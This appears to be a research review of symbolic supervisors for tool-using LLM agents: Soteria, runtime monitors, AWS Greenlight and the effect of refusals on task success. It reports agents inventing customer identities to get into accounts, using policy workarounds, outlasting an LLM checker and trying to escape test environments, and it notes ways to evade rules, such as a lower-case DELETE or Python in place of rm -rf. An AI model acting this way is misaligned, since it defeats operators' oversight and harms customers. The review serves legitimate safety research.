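Agents that follow written procedures are probably the easiest language models to supervise symbolically. Airlines and shops already write procedures for their staff, such as when a clerk may cancel a booking and how much compensation to pay. A language model that does the clerk's job acts by calling software tools, and each call consists of the tool's name and a set of labelled values. The supervisor therefore needs no vision model to recognise the proposed action, and it can look up many of the relevant facts, such as the booking date, in a database.

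The planning ideas carry over with little change. A tool becomes an action, its contract becomes the action model, and the company's procedure becomes the safety specification. *Soteria*, by researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, develops this approach in detail. It checks a plan before the agent starts and checks each tool call again before it runs.

### Turning a procedure into formulas

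A contract covers a single tool. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. Unlike PDDL effects, the contract describes a change to the database only if the change shows up in the tool's output. The supervisor therefore keeps a record of every call, with its arguments and result, and the rules are formulas about this record. One airline rule forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it:

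```
for every call c to cancel-reservation
there is a call d to check-no-flown such that
    d came before c,
    d concerned the same reservation, and
    d returned true
```

This rule has the same form as the `sometime-before` rule for the database, and the same weakness, because an agent can still satisfy it if the flight has taken off since the check. That hardly matters in a conversation of a few minutes, but it could matter for an agent that works through a queue overnight.

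Formulas can also require that a value come from a particular source. To stop the language model from inventing a refund, a rule can require that the amount depend on the result of a reservation lookup. The system tags each value in a plan with the tools whose results went into it. The tag shows only that the lookup contributed to the amount, so a refund of twice the price would also carry the right tag. The airline rules in the experiments compare values directly instead of using these tags.

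A language model drafted the contracts and formulas from the policy documents and tool descriptions. The researchers then went through each policy clause by clause, corrected the drafts and wrote the missing rules by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for an airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for a mixed set of office and computer-administration tasks.

### Checking a plan to cancel a booking

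Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. In the paper's simplified version of the policy, the agent may do this only if the passenger hasn't flown yet and the booking is at most 24 hours old. The language model has to write its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a graph of states in which each transition makes at most one tool call. Conditions called guards determine which branch the agent takes. Slightly simplified, a first attempt might be:

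```
lookup:  resv = get-reservation(RES123), then go to age
age:     hrs = hours-since(resv.booked), then go to decide
decide:  if hrs <= 24, go to cancel; otherwise stop (not permitted)
cancel:  cancel-reservation(RES123), then stop (done)
```

The plan leaves out the check for flown flights. Dafny, a program verifier that proves statements about code automatically, finds this out before the agent has called any tool. For each state *s*, the system first works out Σ(*s*), the facts that must hold whenever a run reaches that state. At `decide`, these are whatever the contracts guarantee about the reservation and the number of hours. Dafny then tries to prove three things:

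```
contracts:  Σ(s) and the guard  ⇒  the called tool's precondition
progress:   Σ(s)                ⇒  at least one guard is true
policy:     every path to an end state satisfies every formula
```

The example passes the progress check because the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. The verifier checks the policy by keeping an imaginary log of the calls along each path. On the path to `done`, the log contains a cancellation but no call to `check-no-flown`, so the formula is false and the system rejects the plan. It reports the failed rule to the language model, which can try again up to eight times. A correct plan calls `check-no-flown` after the lookup and continues only if the answer is true. A plan that called the tool but ignored its answer would fail the same check.

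The proof covers every branch of the plan, including those the agent doesn't take. It requires plans without loops and assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If no attempt passes verification, the agent works from the best partly verified plan, with warnings about the rules Dafny couldn't verify.

### The monitor before each call

The agent carrying out the plan is also a language model, and it may depart from the plan. Suppose it tries to cancel RES123 immediately after the lookup. A monitor adds the proposed call to the record, finds no earlier check for flown flights, blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then makes the check, receives the answer "true" and cancels RES123. The monitor only searches a list of past calls, so it takes very little time compared with the language model.

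After each call, the monitor compares the result with the contract. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't cancelled, the system stops the run, because the contract is wrong and so is any proof that relied on it.

A monitor doesn't look ahead, so it couldn't protect the database from the scheduled deletion. This weakness matters much less here, because nearly all of the 98 rules restrict a call that the agent makes, for example by forbidding it until something else has happened. Only the agent can break such a rule, and it can always choose not to make the call. An exception is the rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it, which no single call violates. For this rule, plan verification confirms that every successful path includes reading the file back, and the monitor checks again at the end of the task.

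The agent is normally given the plan as a list of remaining steps and can still take other permitted actions. For example, if the customer also asks about reservation RES456, the agent can look it up. A strict mode allows only the plan's next step, so it would block this harmless lookup.

### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and terminals. Four models attempted each task once, at low reasoning effort where that could be set. For comparison, the same models worked with the policy in their prompt and either no guard or one of three other guards. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check compliance with written rules.

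The table gives the safe success rate with *Soteria*, followed in brackets by the best rate among the four alternatives:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

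In eight of the twelve comparisons, none of the three other guards did better than no guard, so blocking bad calls can't be the main source of the gains. The retail tasks suggest that the gains come mainly from telling the agent what to do next. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 would often identify the customer, look up the order and the product, and then hand the conversation to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the expected type of change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, but in all of them when it had a plan that named the next step.

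Stronger models have since replaced all four, and a plan would help less with a model that abandons fewer tasks. It is harder to guess whether newer models would also break fewer rules. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of the airline tasks and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 42%, but both broke one in about 12% of the retail tasks.

Whether the full system improved the Toolathlon results depends on how much the rules matter. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in eight of those 13. With the full system, it completed eight tasks and broke no rules. The number of tasks completed without a violation therefore rose from five to eight, but if the violations were harmless, the system only reduced the number of completed tasks by five. Many of the violations probably were harmless. The most common was writing a file without first reading it or listing the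 folder, and although those checks are sensible, skipping them is seldom dangerous.

The full system makes airline and retail tasks more expensive because it needs a new plan each time the customer says something. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 32 cents without a guard and 80 cents with the full system. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the full system reduced the cost from 97 cents to 43.

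### Verified plans that the agent didn't follow

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Tasks with no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Tasks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Plus verification in Dafny | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
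| Plus ready-made sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| Plus the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

A sub-plan is a verified procedure, such as a refund, that a larger plan can use as a single step. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans written by GPT-5.4-mini passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything out. A verified plan offers little protection if the agent is free to do something else, and without the monitor the agent still broke a rule in one task out of five.

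The conformance therefore comes from the monitor, and much of the success seems to come from the plans. The contribution of the Dafny proofs is less certain. On their own, they raised safe success by two percentage points for one model (one task out of 50) and not at all for the other. The experiment did not test the monitor with unverified plans, so the proofs might contribute more or less once a monitor is in place.

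Single runs on 50 tasks are also noisy. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight. *Soteria* averaged a safe success rate of 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference in violations was clearer: AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run and *Soteria* had none. Noise of this size is far too small to explain the 32-point airline gap for Opus 4.6.

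### Zero violations of which rules?

The system had 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark, while no alternative exceeded 93%. But as with SafeTap's shield, the system enforces the same rules that define a violation, so a working monitor has to score 100%. The result does show that agents can still finish tasks while monitored.

The researchers also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is good engineering practice, but they made these changes after seeing how agents behaved on the same tasks, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes a new set of rules would contain after a few hours' work.

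The published list still appears to contain some. The paper prints all 98 formulas, and several are weaker than the policies they are meant to express:

| Policy | What the printed formula requires | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| An insured customer may cancel for reasons of health or weather (according to a plan printed in the same paper) | the booking is insured | an insured customer who has changed their mind |
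| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | the amount is one of the two | $100 per passenger for a delay |
| The payment method for an exchange comes from the customer's profile or the order | the method is in the profile, or the agent has looked up the order | any method, because another rule makes the agent look up the order anyway |
| Database queries that delete rows must say which rows | a query containing "DELETE" also contains "WHERE" | the same command in lower case, which databases accept |

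The printed versions abbreviate some details, so the running code may be stricter. If it isn't, an agent could pay a family of four $400 for a delay instead of $200 and still count as fully conformant. The rules can also refuse harmless actions. One rule, meant to stop terminal commands from deleting data files, blocks any command that contains the letters "rm" and an extension such as ".csv", so it would stop a harmless program called `format.py` from reading a `.csv` file.

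Finding these gaps doesn't require access to the language model, which supports the claim that symbolic rules can be audited. But the rules had already been through a clause-by-clause review and an audit of the results, which is more attention than many companies would give them.

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the policy itself. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which customers may cancel at any time, and then cancelled it. The researchers call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit, so its designers seem to have accepted that outcome. The written rules are consistent with that score, since an agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that nobody had flown and then cancel without breaking any of them. To forbid the workaround, someone has to decide that it isn't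 allowed and write a rule about the order of upgrades and cancellations.

### What other studies add

Other systems check calls against written rules without first verifying a plan. According to *Soteria*, AgentSpec's rules name a triggering event and the conditions to test when it occurs, and Agent-C adds constraints on the order of calls and on where data come from. *Soteria* translated its own formulas into AgentSpec's format for the comparison. AgentSpec still let violations through on every benchmark, presumably because its format can't express all of the conditions. The comparison therefore tests what each notation can express as much as how well each system enforces its rules.

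Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a larger experiment on the same principle, in which a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program verifies them. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the combination succeeded 80.1% of the time and broke no constraints, while guardrails made of generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time. When language models checked their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the errors to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic. A symbolic checker handles both correctly, so the result is a strong argument for using one to enforce medication limits and spending caps. It is a weaker argument for using one on rules that depend on what a customer meant. The absence of violations has the same limitation as before if the verifier enforced the same constraints that were used for scoring.

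In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale medical researchers use for certainty of evidence. Seven claims received the lowest grade, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on only one or two studies in a narrow domain. Of the 38 studies in the review, they rated six as having a low risk of bias, 14 moderate and 12 high. The other six made no empirical claim to rate.

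One household study found that runtime monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65.37%, but such monitors guarantee safety only over single steps or short sequences. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the rules without also making the agent less useful. They list enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. Soteria tries to solve that problem by combining plan verification with monitoring, but it depends on people getting the rules right and has so far been tested on one set of benchmarks by its own developers.

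The review also has weaknesses. A single reviewer did the original screening, although three others later repeated a search and agreed well with one another. The team didn't keep individual records of the papers it excluded after reading them in full.

### AWS Greenlight

Companies can already try a commercial supervisor of this kind. In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced AgentCore Policy, which runs outside the agent's own code and blocks unauthorised actions (*Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). According to S&P Global (2026), users describe their rules in ordinary language and the service translates them into Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed.

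AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, also examines the rules before they take effect. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

1. The agent starts with no access to any tool or network destination, and the company decides which ones to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls.
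3. An automated reasoning program looks for rules that conflict and for routes to resources that the agent isn't supposed to reach.
4. Staff see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, and then accept or reject it.
5. A gateway or a sandbox outside the agent checks every call against the accepted rules.

The search in step 3 is the main advance over AgentCore Policy. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that the solver works through every order in which the agent could call its tools. It can therefore find permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For instance, an agent that can read customer records and send email to any address could leak those records. This form of lookahead helps with rules that an auditor can't judge one at a time. Step 4 also helps by revealing false refusals before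 they affect anyone. It helps less with false permissions, because a list of the calls a rule would block doesn't include those it wrongly allows.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for the service with a calculation that Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps, it will get through 1,000 steps without one only about 35% of the time. The arithmetic is roughly right:

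0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

It assumes that errors are independent and that none can be corrected later. A supervisor also catches only the errors that break a rule. If half of the agent's errors are actions that are permitted but wrong, such as booking the wrong one of two allowed flights, then perfect enforcement would raise the figure to about 61%, which is a real improvement but still far too low to leave the agent unsupervised.

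The company's marketing is bolder. In Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, AWS tells start-ups that automated reasoning controls agent actions "with full coverage". Its technical documentation is more careful, and Dickson praises it for listing the assumptions behind each kind of result. As CBINEWS relays his account, it includes these limits:

- The analysis takes a tool's report as true. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the mistake lies outside the proof.
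- The service can't tell who is a manager unless a rule or the call itself contains that information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- Some checks end without a conclusion.
- The access analysis covers the gateway that the company names and doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one.

Most of these are the conditions of the shield's theorem applied to a commercial product. The first two concern correct symbols, and the last requires that nothing can bypass the supervisor. The point about spelling would also apply to the lower-case deletion command. "Full coverage" can therefore mean only that the solver considers every case the model can represent, and, as Dickson observes, a consistent rulebook can still be wrong.

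Getting the rules right may take most of the work. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Millward (2026) reports that Garman told consultants that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice. LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Soteria's researchers needed a few hours for each set of 24 to 41 rules, and those rules came from short policy documents written for a benchmark. Real policies conflict with one another, have unwritten exceptions, and change over time.

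Greenlight can also propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity, and AWS expects people to intervene less often over time. Staff must still approve each change, but the proposals may gradually loosen the rules for the same reason that engineers' own corrections do.

Some clauses in a written procedure can't become formulas. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. A company could translate the first kind of clause, leave the second in the agent's prompt, and have the supervisor send doubtful cases to a member of staff. Bellamkonda also wants to know what the service does when an agent attempts something no rule covers. The service blocks tools the company hasn't approved, but an agent may use an approved refund tool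 in a situation the rules don't cover. The company has to choose whether to allow such calls, block them or refer them to a person.

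## What does a refusal do to the task?

When a supervisor blocks a call, it prevents one action but leaves the task unfinished. For example, a customer may still want a refund, or a database may still need new data. Whether the agent then finishes the task by permitted means depends on the agent and on what the supervisor returns with the refusal.

### Three success rates

For each run *i* out of *n*, let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Let *V*ᵢ be 1 if the agent broke a rule during the run and 0 if it didn't. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define three rates:

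```
success rate          SR  = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ
safe success rate     SSR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)
unsafe success rate   USR = SR − SSR
```

A proposal that the supervisor rejects shouldn't count as a violation, because it changes nothing. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) uses this convention.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, first alone and then with a supervisor that makes no mistakes. Alone, it breaks a rule in 35 of the tasks. With the supervisor, it finds a permitted route in eight of those 35 tasks and fails to finish the other 27.

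| Outcome | Alone | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, no violation | 50 | 58 |
| Finished, with a violation | 30 | 0 |
| Unfinished, no violation | 15 | 42 |
| Unfinished, with a violation | 5 | 0 |
| **SR / SSR / USR** | **80% / 50% / 30%** | **58% / 58% / 0%** |

The supervisor sharply lowered the overall success rate, but every success it removed had involved a violation, and the safe success rate rose.

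Some of the 42 unfinished tasks may not be failures either. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the agent should decline. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) therefore evaluates the decision separately from the outcome, so a justified halt counts as correct even though the task is unfinished.

An agent can obey the rules without finishing its task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials, but also completed the task in only 66.8%.

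### What agents do after a block

Suppose the shield has refused the database agent's import. The agent could back up the table, wait for the deletion and then import. It could also report that the job is impossible, or keep proposing the same import until it runs out of time. Or it could load the data with a general-purpose command that the supervisor doesn't recognise as an import, which would have the same result as the refused import.

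Coding agents seldom give up when an action is refused. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 current agents 89 programming tasks under ordinary security restrictions, such as a short list of permitted websites. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents learned of them only through error messages. Seven tasks had no permitted solution. On the other 82, the restrictions lowered the success rate from 72.5% to 65.1%. More runs timed out (16.4%, up from 12.0%) or ended with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%), but the share that stopped early hardly changed.

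In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues ran 100 times under the restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled. The extra cost nearly always came from the agent building a workaround, such as compiling a program from source because it couldn't download the finished version. These workarounds stayed within the restrictions, but the same persistence is dangerous when a rule covers one tool but not another that has the same effect.

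Some refusals leave the agent with nothing it can do. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn a shop's written policy into rules for tool calls. The model turned the instruction to authenticate each customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools used to authenticate. Their compiler finds such rules by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it. It checks rules one at a time, so it can still miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

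### When a language model does the checking

The best-known evidence that refusals hurt task performance comes from a March 2026 study by Sah and colleagues. It tested two small open models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A plain agent called tools directly. In two other versions, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposal, and the stricter checker had the company's rules in its prompt. Three runs of every combination of task, model and version gave 2,970 episodes.

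The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Sah and colleagues report recovery rates after a block ranging from nearly zero to 21%. The rates vary widely in their detailed breakdowns, and one of the near-zero rates, for retail, is based on three rejections. The versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

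These figures don't show that refusals ruined tasks the agent would otherwise have completed safely:

| Model and domain | Plain agent: SR | SSR | Stricter checker: SR | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

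Safe success was just as low without the checker. One cause was that the models invented customers' details. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 93.7% of its retail episodes. In one, the customer was reluctant to share information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. Under its printed prompt, the checker must approve every identity lookup, so it would let this kind of violation through. A symbolic check could compare each name and postcode with the customer's messages. Sah and colleagues similarly recommend tracing identifiers to their source.

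The checker also couldn't guarantee that a rejected proposal would be blocked, because the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 episodes, and ending those runs instead would have changed each success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The study is therefore weak evidence about symbolic supervisors. Its supervisor was a prompted language model that the agent could outlast, and its agents seldom succeeded to begin with. But it does show that detecting a violation is a different skill from finding a permitted alternative.

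Much of the extra computation came from using a language model to plan and check, which a symbolic supervisor avoids. Yu and colleagues compared fixed rules with a language-model verifier on airline tasks. An average simulated conversation took 20.1 seconds with no check, 21.3 seconds with fixed rules and 37.1 seconds with the verifier. Task success did not differ significantly between the two checks.

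Tokens per run can also be a misleading measure of efficiency. *AutoOntologyBench* divides the total number of tokens by the number of safe successes. By that measure, GLM-4-9B's airline runs were more efficient with the stricter checker, using about 2.8 million tokens per safe success instead of 8.7 million. The first figure is based on seven safe successes and the second on one, so they only illustrate how the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion.

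### Refusals that rescue the task

A forbidden action may itself make a task fail. In the τ²-bench airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message to alert an operator.

Their remedy, published in July 2026, was four gates, the fixed checks described earlier. One blocks ineligible cancellations, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before editing it. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

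| Agent | Success without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-4o-mini result held up in a larger set of new runs. The GPT-5.2 gain has not been replicated, and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates also made GPT-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. In one of them, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, because the gate checks the booking, not the customer's story. No configuration without gates handled it correctly more than once.

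The gates also failed in several ways:

- The baggage gate, the one with a precision of 5%, wrongly blocked 40 calls.
- In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept running into a gate and failed all five times.
- GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks in which gates fired.
- In a small retail test, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The shop's tools already reject most forbidden calls, and a coding error made one gate block corrected retries.

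Even accurate refusals may lower task success. The passenger gate was right in all nine of its blocks, yet success rose by four points when the researchers removed it from a set of five gates. That may be noise, but a correct refusal can also leave the agent without a workable next step. The gates are also designed to let a call through if they crash, which avoids false refusals but allows false permissions.

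Reddy and colleagues measured whether the final database was right, so a run could succeed even if the agent had broken a procedural rule on the way. Yu and colleagues counted violations too, using a hand-written set of rules separate from the ones their gate enforced. Their agent, a 26-billion-parameter open model, produced these rates:

| Domain | Without the gate: SR / SSR / USR | With the gate: SR / SSR / USR |
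|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39.2% / 32.4% / 6.8% | 47.6% / 47.6% / 0% |
| Retail | 52.4% / 41.0% / 11.4% | 50.2% / 47.8% / 2.4% |

The retail row resembles the invented example, with slightly fewer successes but more safe successes. This gain almost disappears if we read the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes, because the ungated agent's safe success rate is then already 47.1%. The airline gain remains under either reading.

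### Choosing a response

The verdict on an action doesn't settle what should happen next. *POLAR* (2026) can use the same verdict to veto a call, ask for consent or merely write a log entry. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let the author of each rule choose whether to stop the agent, consult the user, run a predefined action or make the language model re-examine its plan. The main options have different requirements and risks:

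| Response | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | a state in which stopping is safe | the work stays half finished |
| Ask a person | someone available who can see exactly what the agent will do | delay, or approval out of habit |
| Substitute the nearest safe action | a definition of "nearest" that respects the user's intent | the agent does something nobody asked for |
| Return a reason | a clear explanation of the failed rule | the agent ignores it, or learns what the check overlooks |
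| Supply a verified plan | a model of the goal as well as the dangers | the plan is wrong, or the agent departs from it |

Stopping isn't always safe, even though it seems the most cautious choice. If someone halts the database agent before it makes a backup, the scheduled job still deletes the table.

Asking a person for approval works only if the approval covers one specific action. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to the exact call, its arguments and the current state of the database, and lets the agent use each confirmation only once. Otherwise the agent might make two exchanges when the customer had agreed to one.

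They also tested whether giving reasons helps, using five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Agents that received a bare refusal later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the refused actions. Agents that were told which rule they had broken and given a hint did so for 9.1%, and they repeated blocked calls less often. Both figures are low partly because some of the refused actions were never permissible. Task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with reasons. The two-point difference between the guarded versions could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the gain Wu and colleagues found when they returned reasons to a kitchen planner.

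Sankar and colleagues look for a substitute for a refused tool call by searching a finite list of edits to its arguments and proving that the edited call obeys the policy. Argument values caused 252 of 1,613 refusals, and the search found a permitted edit for 88 of those 252, usually within milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method instead of the one the agent proposed. That correction is sensible, but it wouldn't suit a customer who no longer has the original card. The researchers ran the search only on recorded refusals, so it is not known how agents or customers would respond to the edited calls.

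A verified plan gives the agent the most help, and the plans in *Soteria* seem to account for much of its success. Planning also helped when tools returned unclear results. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a local model reached a certified recovery in 30 of 58 episodes with planning assistance, compared with nine of 58 when its prompt contained only the evidence. The benefit varies between models. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that checked help with recovery raised safe completion by up to 22.2 points over blocking alone for one model. They treat stopping as correct when no safe route remains.

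All the forms of help assume that the agent will accept the rule once it has a permitted way forward. Some agents will look for an unguarded route to the same effect, or supply false information to satisfy the check. The first is harder if rules cover effects rather than named tools, and the second is harder if the supervisor takes facts from the database rather than from the agent's own statements. When the attempt is itself alarming, the supervisor should not respond with a reason or a substitute action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags models' attempts to escape a test environment. The system then blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

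## Can it supervise agents with open-ended tools?

An airline agent has about a dozen tools, and someone can write down what each one does. A coding agent usually has a shell and may also have a web browser. The shell can run any program on the machine, so running a command is a single action with an unlimited range of effects. The agent can also install programs that were unknown when the action model was finished.

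Suppose the owner of the database gives the agent a deletion tool, a shell and an email account, and makes three requests:

| Request | What the proposed call reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the table `orders_2019` | the action and the table | little, if the action model is right |
| Run `tidy.py` | the name of the script | which files, tables and websites the script will touch |
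| Email the table's users and persuade them to give it up | the recipients, attachments and wording | whether the email is honest |

A shield or a monitor can handle the first request. For the second, the supervisor could examine the script's text, but a script can assemble a command from fragments or download another script, and no program can predict what every other program will do. Blocking particular commands gives even less protection. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* list it as a misunderstanding that a rule against `rm -rf`, a common deletion command, means an agent can never delete your files. A few lines of Python would delete them without that command.

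The third request raises a different problem because the owner presumably doesn't want the agent to mislead anyone, and that rule has no agreed symbolic form. The email might truthfully say that a backup exists but omit that it lacks last week's orders. Whether this is misleading depends on what the readers already know and what they need the table for, and two people who accept the rule could disagree about the email.

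### How many rules can become formulas

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. In 49, the agent receives no safety rules. Another 19 state only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five state checkable rules that apply to all of the agent's tasks, and all five are for agents with a specific job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules.

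These counts cover only what researchers have written down, and more may be possible. But Hong and colleagues also considered writing rules for the benchmarks that had none, and found that the expected answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, because that would violate privacy, yet in another task it should answer almost the same question.

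They then examined 126 requirements for three agents with specific jobs, and judged that a symbolic check could enforce 93 of them, or 74%:

| Agent | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as comparing a call's arguments with a database record, and five needed temporal logic or tracking of where information goes. The overall share depends heavily on the mix of agents. Language models wrote the medical requirements. A requirement can also count as enforceable when the facts needed to check it are missing. Hong and colleagues left ten of the medical checks unbuilt because an expert would have had to supply details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

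The other 33 requirements were mostly about conversation. Some set the agent's tone, barred it from inventing information, or fixed the order of its questions. Others took common sense to apply, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks. An engineer can sometimes substitute a cruder rule. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule would deny compensation to most customers with a valid claim.

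The checks didn't make the agents less useful:

| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The two airline gains could be due to chance, while the other two were statistically significant.

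The most informative comparison for open-ended agents used the medical agent without any checks. The agent normally had eight tools, each for one kind of request. When it instead had two general tools that could send any web request to the records system, violations rose from 23% of runs to 39%, and from 62% to 78% when the user was trying to manipulate it. The agent completed slightly more tasks with the general tools, 64% against 59%. Where the work allows it, an engineer can therefore gain some safety by giving the agent narrower tools before writing any rules.

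### Generic rules fire on honest work

Writing rules for every tool is impractical when the tools keep changing. One alternative is to write a few rules that apply to any tool. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested five such rules by feeding recorded runs to a monitor, without running any agents. Each rule requires approval before a certain kind of action: destroying something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. A program sorted tools into these kinds by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "purge".

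Many of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and files that an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). That false-alarm rate is far too high for a supervisor that blocks actions automatically.

The false alarms are due more to the recordings than to temporal logic. An AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, the original request, so the user has no chance to approve anything later. The approval condition therefore always fails, and the rules reduce to checking for risky verbs. In the banking tasks, where the job is to make payments, they fired in 79.2% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench recordings, where customers reply throughout the conversation, and found an approval before the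 change in 52.5% of them. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there, but those recordings contain no attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

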